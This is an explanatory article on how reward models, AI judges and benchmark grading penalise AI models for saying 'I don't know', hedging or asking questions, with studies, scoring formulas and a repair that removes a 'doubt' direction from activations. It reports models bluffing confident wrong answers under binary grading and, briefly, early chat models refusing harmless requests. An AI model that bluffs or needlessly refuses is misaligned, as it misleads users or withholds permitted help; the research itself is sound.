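# When opting out or asking for help is penalised by learned evaluators

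## What is a learned evaluator, and when does it penalise someone?

A learned evaluator is a scoring system whose standards come at least partly from training data. It takes in a piece of work or a record and returns a number, a grade, or a choice between two options. Companies that build language models (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text in reply to a prompt) use learned evaluators to train and test their models. Some schools use learned evaluators to grade essays, and some employers use them to sort job applications.

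Sometimes it is sensible to hold back or ask for help, such as by saying "I don't know", asking a question before starting, leaving an optional box empty, or requesting captions for a video interview. These acts can look like weaker performance in a written record, and a system that learned its standards from examples may score them that way.

### Reward models, AI judges and answer keys

A reward model is a model trained on comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. People, or another AI system, look at two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, fit it with an output that yields a single number, and adjust it until the chosen replies tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. The link between numbers and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons,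 the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of reply A. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

Suppose two replies are equally good and both score 2.0. The difference between their scores is zero, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them opens with a few words of doubt, and those words lower its score by 0.5, the difference becomes −0.5 and its chance of winning drops to about 38%. A deduction of 1 would bring it to 27%, and a deduction of 2 to 12%.

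The same arithmetic also converts raters' choices into score gaps. If raters pick the version that expresses doubt only 38 times in 100, training pushes the reward model towards scoring it half a point lower, even though nobody decided to penalise doubt. Raters do seem to have this preference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined texts that human judges had chosen or rejected and found a bias against hedged language, but no corresponding preference for emphatic certainty. The reward model in the same study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

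An AI judge is a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt, so it needs no such training. In a well-known prompt that Lambert reprints, the criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the judge is instructed not to favour the longer reply or the one that comes first. None of these criteria covers candour about the limits of one's knowledge, so how much candour counts depends on what the judge learned in its own training.

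*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that judges that choose between two replies give only a relative verdict, which is awkward when training needs a separate score for each reply. One common solution is a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Lambert quotes a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its first criterion is that the reply names exactly five. A reply that first asked what the museum already owned would fail that criterion and most of the other nine criteria.

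Developers sometimes train the judge as well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each sample reply, and the judge learns to reproduce their median score. Taking the median removes one model's error but not a bias that all the models share. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but only slightly biased, while AI-generated preference data have little noise but more bias.

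An answer-key grader is simpler than either. A program extracts the final answer from a reply, compares it with the correct one, and returns 1 or 0. For the sum of all primes below 20, a reply ending in 77 earns 1. This is not a learned evaluator, because its standard is the answer key. In practice the distinction is less clear. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that a language model does the grading in four of them. It warns that such graders may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct.

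### How a small deduction becomes a habit

Any of these evaluators can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model under training writes several replies to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The usual set-up also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. Lambert derives that, if training reached its ideal end point, the probability of a reply would be proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score.

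If the model was at first equally likely to write the plain version or the doubtful one, and β is 0.1 (a value chosen only for illustration), the deduction of 0.5 multiplies the odds against the doubtful version by e^5, about 148. Its share falls from one in two to less than one in a hundred. With a larger β of 0.5, its share would still be 27%. Actual training runs stop short of the ideal, so these figures show the direction and rough strength of the effect but don't predict how any particular model will behave.

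Scores can also affect which replies users see without being used to train the model. Some systems generate many replies and show the user only the one with the highest score. When two replies are otherwise equal, a deduction of any size always rules out the penalised one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents how a minor scoring quirk turned into a habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" above replies to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", but the word also spread to replies outside that setting, and some of those replies went back into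 later training data. OpenAI does not specify what kind of evaluator gave the reward. The reward favoured a word rather than penalising doubt, but a penalty would shape a model's habits in the same way.

### Who holds back, and who asks

Six behaviours matter here. AI systems under training show some of them, people under assessment show others, and a few occur on both sides.

| Behaviour | AI system under training | Person being assessed |
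|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Replies "I don't know" | Leaves an exam question blank |
| Expressing doubt | Answers, with "I'm not entirely sure, but" | Hedges in an essay or interview |
| Asking a question | Requests missing details before doing the task | Asks a tutoring program for a hint |
| Withholding optional data | Seldom arises | Skips a voluntary field on an application form |
| Requesting an accommodation | Does not arise | Asks for captions or extra time because of a disability |
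| Using an unusual format | Departs from the expected layout | Writes in a dialect, or answers in a different medium |

The two columns describe different phenomena, which harm different people. A reward model that gives a low score to "I don't know" mainly harms the users who later receive a confident, made-up answer instead. When a hiring model gives a low score to an applicant who asked for captions, the applicant loses a chance at a job and perhaps a legal right.

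The causes differ too. Training repeatedly adjusts a system using its scores until its behaviour changes. An applicant usually gets one score and a rejection, often without knowing why, and may at most learn to keep quiet next time. Doubt in a reply is also information about that reply, whereas a request for extra time is information about a person, and an evaluator may draw conclusions from it that are unrelated to the work. Signalling theory deals with this kind of inference. So a finding about how reward models score the phrase "I'm not sure" is not evidence about how hiring software treats disability, and the two need separate tests.

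### Forgone credit and mark-downs

"Penalty" covers two mechanisms. One is forgone credit, where holding back earns nothing but a guess might have earned something. Kalai and colleagues describe this as normal for AI benchmarks. Under binary grading, a correct answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, including expressing uncertainty, omitting a dubious detail or asking for clarification. An honest "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, with no points deducted for either. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score, as in multiple-choice exams, because a guess might be right.

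The other mechanism is a mark-down, in which the evaluator gives the same content a lower score because of a request, a silence, an expression of doubt or an unusual form. An example is the reward model that deducts half a point for a few hedging words.

An evaluator can penalise abstention without penalising expressed doubt, or the reverse. A program that only checks whether a reply ends in "77" gives full marks to "I'm not entirely sure, but 77" and none to a reply that abstains. A reward model may give a polite refusal a respectable score but mark down a correct answer for its hesitant tone.

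The remedies also differ. Forgone credit comes from the scoring rule, which anyone can read and its owner can change, for instance by deducting points for wrong answers. A mark-down comes from a trained model, so someone has to measure it before anyone can correct it.

### The matched-pair test

A matched-pair test measures a mark-down by comparing the scores of two cases that differ only in the feature under study. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for expressions of doubt. For a question about Australia's capital, one answer would read "The answer is Canberra" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". Both give the same answer to the same question, so any difference in score comes from the added words.

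The comparison covered five reward models, including the leader of a standard public ranking. When the answer was wrong, all five significantly favoured the version without the hedge. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. The study did not examine how much of this bias language models acquire when trained on such scores.

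Comparing the average scores of hedged and unhedged replies is misleading, even with a large sample, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. Hedged replies may cluster on hard questions or contain more errors, so the averages can differ widely even if the reward model is completely insensitive to hedging. The causal effect of a feature such as hedging is the average of R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)), where R is the score, X the prompt, Y(1) the reply with the feature and Y(0) the same reply without it.

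Real replies rarely come in such pairs, so researchers often have a language model write the missing one, but the model tends to tidy the text as well. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction, so comparing the original with the rewrite also measures the effect of the typos. They therefore rewrite twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites, since both have been tidied in the same way. The method is sound if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the feature.

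Fixed wording, as in the Canberra pair, avoids the rewriter, but the doubtful version is seven words longer. Fein and colleagues found that greater length raises the rewards some models give and lowers those of others. Earlier, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical replies, which left the length almost unchanged. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards when the stated confidence was higher, whether raters had chosen or rejected the reply. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain why reward models penalise expressed doubt.

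The same logic applies to people. An investigator can send employers two equivalent applications, one of which mentions a disability, and count the replies to each.

### When a lower score is fair

A matched-pair test can show that a deduction exists, but the deduction is sometimes fair. Fein and colleagues propose that an evaluator competent at the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. On this view, a modest deduction for hedging a correct answer is acceptable because the plain version is clearer to the user. A deduction is unfair when it puts a hedged answer, right or wrong, below a plain wrong one.

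One objection is that this order also rewards luck, since a blind guess that turns out right ranks above an honest "probably". Whether honest doubt scores better on average than guessing depends on the size of the gaps between the ranks, not just their order, and on how often the guesses are wrong.

For the other behaviours, a lower score is fair if it reflects something the assessment is meant to measure. A clarifying question deserves a lower score when the prompt already contained the answer or every sensible reading led to the same result. Abstention deserves one when the respondent knew the answer. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, a routine way of stopping a program, and he counts hedging and excessive refusal among the common signs of training pushed too far. An evaluator that never marked down caution would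 encourage more hedging and needless refusals. In practice, though, abstention is hard to score fairly because a single reply seldom reveals whether its author knew the answer.

An evaluator may fairly score format when format is part of the skill being tested. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* receives its format reward only if its output is valid JSON, a strict data format, which is reasonable because software has to parse that output. The same criterion applies to people. Having the questions read aloud defeats the purpose of a reading test but not of an algebra test, so lowering an algebra score for it would be unfair. If a form calls a field optional, leaving it empty should not count against the applicant.

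## When does the scoring rule make "I don't know" a losing answer?

Binary grading favours even a wild guess over "I don't know". If a benchmark asks for the birthday of an obscure person, a date picked at random has about one chance in 365 of earning the point.

### Why a guess beats abstaining

Kalai and colleagues prove in general (Observation 1) that abstaining is never the best reply to a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. A binary grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other reply. The test-taker doesn't know which reply that is, but it is on a finite list of possible replies, so their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1. At least one reply must therefore have a probability above zero. Its expected score equals that probability, while the expected score of abstaining is zero.

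The same reasoning applies to asking for clarification. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, opens with three chatbots' answers to "What does PGGB stand for?" Each chatbot invented an expansion instead of asking for the context. On a binary benchmark, asking would have given up whatever small chance the invented answer had of being marked correct.

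The proof assumes that the grader would accept some answer other than an abstention. It therefore does not apply when the answer key lists "unknown" as correct, as it often does in BBQ, a test of social bias. For example, one BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The proof also concerns what maximises a score, not what models do. The two are linked because developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores.

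A benchmark can favour a less reliable model, as the results for two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher. If the benchmark also deducted a point for each error, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

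The researchers then told both models to make their best guess every time. GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. It attempted about 62 more questions per 100 than before and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

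### What ten benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which have no option to abstain, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions from many fields. On SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software, a model scores zero whether it submits a faulty repair or admits that it could not find the fault.

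The exception is WildBench, in which an AI judge rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The judge is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods). "I don't know" might therefore earn some credit, but less than a reply containing made-up facts. This conclusion is based only on the instructions, because the survey did not measure how judges score such replies.

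Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the survey chose prominent ones. One of its sources, the HELM framework, contains hundreds of evaluations, and a fraction of them allow "I don't know". HLE also publishes a calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is no substitute for a penalty, since a model that answered every question wrongly while claiming 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration error. They object to the headline scores, which developers compete on and which a separate honesty test is unlikely to outweigh.

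### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

A penalty for errors changes the arithmetic. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, and let the scores be +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. The expected score of answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That fraction is the confidence threshold, t. The same relation read backwards gives the penalty that produces a chosen threshold: L = t/(1 − t). Take a model that has a 60% chance of being right:

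| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Expected score of answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The first version of the paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives a penalty of 3, which the journal version uses. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds.

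An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, answering raises the expected score only when p is above 0.75, just as it does with a penalty of 3 for errors. The two scales rank models identically, but a model that declined every question would score 0 on the penalty scale and 75% on the partial-credit scale.

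A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the right choice, but a model needs to know how likely it is to be right to choose correctly. If a model is 95% sure of an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, it will answer under a penalty of 3 or even 9 and lose points on average. A low score under a penalty can therefore mean that the model ignored the rule, or that it followed the rule but overestimated its accuracy.

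The penalty for a wrong answer, L, should depend on how much harm the error would do. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a made-up weight limit for a lift, which could do more harm than a made-up acronym. The recent "net score" sets L at 1 everywhere, which rewards a model for answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than the usual confidence threshold of zero, but not suitable for every use.

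### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Some benchmarks penalised wrong answers before 2025, but most of them did not state the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule with each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. They also want this wording added to the established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, not just to special hallucination tests.

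They want the rule stated because nobody can choose well between a cautious model and a bold one when the penalty is hidden. The cautious model scores better if the penalty turns out to be high and the bold one if it is low, so no single model is best unless it is always right. Once the prompt gives the threshold t, one model can be best at every setting by answering when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstaining otherwise. Developers would not have to agree on one correct threshold, because even an arbitrary number allows objective grading if the prompt states it.

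In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule in the prompt would change which models developers prefer. They applied a simple safeguard against hallucination to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 stated in the prompt, the safeguard raised every model's score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

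When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model chose the better of its two answers. This procedure also came out slightly ahead, which shows that a second attempt helps accuracy a little, but not that abstaining has no downside.

Stating the rule also helped when there was no safeguard. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 averaged 0.02 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero even when told the rule, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

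### Do models follow a stated rule?

The proposal depends on models adjusting to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt gave the scoring rule, with a penalty of up to 100, and asked for either an answer with a numerical confidence or the word "ABSTAIN". The questions came from HLE, from the hardest part of GPQA, and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

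The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence stayed level. The table gives results on HLE for five of the ten models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91%. Scores are points divided by 1 + L, to make different penalties comparable. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its own confidence | Actual score | Score had it acted on its own confidence |
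|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

These losses have two different causes. GPT-5-nano reported modest confidence but answered anyway. It would have lost almost nothing if it had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted in line with its stated confidence more often than any other model, but that confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 73 percentage points on average, so always acting on it would still have led to a large loss. On GSM8K, where the models were usually right, none would have gained more than 0.02 at high penalties by acting on its stated confidence.

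Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain, but it made almost no difference. They never showed the models the threshold, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence. This is a harder task than the one Kalai and colleagues propose. Several of the models were also small, cheap versions, and each HLE result at a given penalty is based on 128 questions.

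Models do better when the prompt spells out the procedure. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and a Qwen model. In the last phase, they told each model to choose an answer, rate its confidence, and give the answer only if that confidence exceeded a stated threshold. The models used their confidence to follow this instruction.

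In an earlier phase of the same study, the researchers directly altered Gemma 3's internal activity. The model abstained less when they strengthened the pattern associated with high confidence and more when they suppressed it. This is good evidence that confidence can affect whether a model abstains, but it comes from favourable conditions. The prompt in that phase warned that some questions might have no correct answer and recommended playing safe, and the main analyses left out a Llama model that abstained only 4% of the time.

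A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still not follow the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the items in that study when the threshold was 10%. The most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the rule exactly should have answered every item.

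Moon tested the wording of Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from successive stages of their training. With the rule stated at a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no consistent policy would do. The models were responding to the offer of a particular phrase and hardly at all to the penalty for an error.

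Moon also tested whether the models failed because they did not know how likely they were to be correct, by stating the probability in the prompt. A prompt might give a candidate answer a 70% probability of being correct and ask the model whether to give it or abstain. The rule requires answering at a threshold of 0.5 and abstaining at 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching sharply at it. Poor self-knowledge therefore cannot explain the whole failure in these models.

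These results conflict less than they appear to. In all cases but one, the four large models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, although not enough to avoid negative scores. The small models barely reacted. Size may explain the difference, but the studies also differed in wording, question type and whether the model saw a threshold or only a penalty, and no experiment has separated these causes. A high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model follows the rule, and it is better to test whether the model's decisions change with the threshold.

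If a model cannot apply a threshold itself, its developer can ask it for a confidence figure and withhold answers that fall below the threshold, as described in the last column of the table above. This approach needs a trustworthy figure, and one adjusted on a single kind of question may not be reliable on another. Moon calibrated such a filter on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter did worse than the plain instruction to answer or say "I abstain". Developers can also build the penalty into training, but that has its own problems.

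### Benchmarks that charge for errors

A penalty can change which model ranks first even if no model changes its behaviour. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed a test of factual knowledge on this principle, citing the argument that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. A correct answer adds a point, an error subtracts one, and a refusal to answer scores zero. Scores run from −100 to 100, and the implied threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right.

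In early results, DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* listed only five models with scores above zero, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 13. That model answered 54% of the questions correctly, but in 88% of the remaining cases it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the previous leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, got only 36% right but was much more likely to abstain when it didn't have the answer.

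Scores have since risen a long way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the improvement.

The penalty for wrong answers determines which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and gives a wrong answer in only 11% of the cases where it fails to give a correct one. Together, these figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would be well ahead if the models were ranked by accuracy, and a user who can easily check answers might still prefer it because it answers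 more questions correctly.

Some newer benchmarks penalise errors by withholding credit instead. In the legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination scores zero. This discourages padding a good answer with invented details, but it doesn't make abstaining worthwhile, because a blank answer also scores zero. Abstaining becomes worthwhile only if errors score below zero or declining earns some credit.

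### Penalties for guessing in human exams

Examiners faced this problem long before AI developers did. Most human tests also use binary scoring, but Kalai and colleagues list several that penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The idea of telling the model the scoring rule came from such exams, which state it in their instructions.

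Exam penalties are usually meant to remove the advantage of blind guessing, which takes a lower threshold than 75% or 90%. On a question with five options, a blind guess has a one-in-five chance of being right. A penalty of a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes the expected score of that guess zero, since the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A candidate who can rule out two options has a one-in-three chance, so guessing gains a sixth of a point on average.

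Such a penalty can therefore be unfair to cautious people. Suppose two candidates have the same knowledge and can each rule out two options on 30 questions. One guesses on all 30 and gains 5 points on average. The other heeds the warning about wrong answers, leaves them blank, and gains nothing. The difference between their marks reflects willingness to take risks, which the exam was not meant to measure. If one group of candidates is more reluctant to guess than another with the same knowledge, the penalty lowers that group's marks.

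Removing the penalty for wrong answers makes leaving questions blank a bigger disadvantage, because the same 30 guesses would then earn 10 points. But it also removes the reason to hesitate, so the instructions can tell everyone to answer every question. That suits an exam, where a wrong answer harms only the candidate. The case for penalising errors is stronger for AI systems, because a user may act on a wrong answer.

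## Do reward models and AI judges mark down doubt and refusal?

In most tests, reward models and AI judges mark down answers that express doubt, often by enough to rank a plainly wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

### Five open reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five publicly available reward models. Three are from the Skywork series and share a training recipe but build on different language models. The fourth comes from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older, weaker OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa. The roughly 27,000 test questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), BigBench (varied reasoning tasks) and PlausibleQA (factual questions with tempting wrong answers).

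When the correct answer was hedged, these models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table gives the figures for each model, averaged over the four question sets, before and after a repair explained below.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge, before | After | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
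| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 28% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 46% | 72% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led the public RewardBench2 ranking at the time, yet it scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged correct one more than half the time. The DeBERTa model's small drop in accuracy is misleading because the model had little accuracy to lose. It picked the correct answer only about half the time even without a hedge.

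The hedge also lowered the scores of wrong answers, where it should have raised them. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of cases on GSM8K and 10% on BigBench. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, only AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA favoured the hedged wrong answer more often than not, at 62.6% of the time.

A penalty for doubt would do less harm if reward models applied it less often to questions they get wrong, but Skywork-Llama-8B applied it almost as often to those questions as to the ones it got right. When it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the question set. When it had ranked them wrongly, it did so in 87% to 100% of cases.

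### Removing the direction for doubt

The repair works on the reward model's activations, the long list of numbers into which the model converts a text before scoring it. Such a list is a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions. If hedging shifts that point in roughly the same direction every time, a developer can find the direction and cancel the shift. Fein and colleagues did this in four steps:

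1. They took 500 examples from each of three question sets and 1,172 from BigBench, with each answer in a plain and a hedged version.
2. They ran both versions through the reward model and recorded the final layer's activations at the last word or word fragment, just before the model computes the score.
3. They averaged the hedged vectors, subtracted the average of the plain ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This is the direction for doubt, p.
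4. For each new reply with vector h, they measured how far h extends along p and subtracted that part: h_new = h − (p · h)p. The model then computed the score from h_new.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the plain answer has the vector (1, 2) and the hedged one has (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the part along p turns both vectors into (−0.32, 0.24), so the two answers get the same score.

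The effect of a hedge varies across real pairs, so the subtraction cancels only the average effect and leaves the variation between questions. This probably explains the most useful result, which is that after the repair, every reward model still tended to favour the plain version of a correct answer when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. When it had ranked them wrongly, it favoured the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations.

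The table shows that the repair almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, and it did little damage elsewhere. Accuracy on RewardBench2 changed by no more than 0.6 points for four of the models and fell from 26.4% to 24.2% for DeBERTa. The direction also captures expressions of uncertainty beyond one stock phrase. In 257 RewardBench2 comparisons where the repair changed the winner, GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each reply expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The new winners averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones.

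The repaired models still scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one in only 44% to 83% of cases, when the ideal is 100%. A related experiment shows that removing too much can do harm. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label that scored highest and whether the reward model had picked the right answer. Removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for confident labels had carried useful information. Removing half as much left the second model's correlation at 0.35, so a developer would have to tune the strength of the removal for each model.

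This research is limited mainly by access to reward models. The matched-pair test requires a reward model's scores, and the repair requires its activations. The developers of the leading chatbots do not give outsiders access to their reward models, so the direct evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### AI judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) ran the equivalent test on AI judges with a benchmark called EMBER. The first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The judge sees a reference answer and decides whether the chatbot's answer is correct. The second part has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect reply, and the judge picks the correct one without a reference. GPT-4o inserted common expressions of doubt or certainty into these texts, and people checked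 that the wording sounded natural.

The first part of the table gives the results for GPT-4's correct answers, and the second part gives the results for all pairs. In the hedged version of a pair, only the correct reply expresses doubt.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Hedged | Correct reply chosen from a pair, plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
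| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Larger judges were generally more robust, but those that did well on one task did not always do well on the other. Llama-3-70B lost 3 points when it checked answers against a reference and 16.5 when it compared pairs of answers. GPT-4o lost 19 points with a reference and 5 on pairs. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the correct answers when they contained doubt, but it also lost accuracy on pairs.

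Llama-3-8B also appeared better at catching GPT-4's errors when the answers expressed doubt, with its accuracy on wrong answers rising from 46.8% to 87.2%. This reflects the same bias, since the judge was rejecting hedged answers whether they were right or wrong. Overall accuracy would partly hide the bias, because the gains on wrong answers offset the losses on correct ones.

Some of the inserted phrases are close to abstentions. For example, one answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives a name. A judge could reasonably treat that as a failure to commit, so part of the drop may come from how strong the wording was.

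The bias can also reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons against the weaker one. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's replies, it won 22.8%. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the bias somewhat but did not eliminate it. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in the much stronger judges of 2026.

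### Where the bias comes from

Reward models may learn to mark down doubt from the human choices they are trained on, but studies conflict on whether people mark it down. Human judges assessed 100 of EMBER's factual answers in plain, emphatic and hedged versions, with three people marking each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and emphatic versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, by contrast, raters seemed to dislike doubt. Across four preference datasets, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

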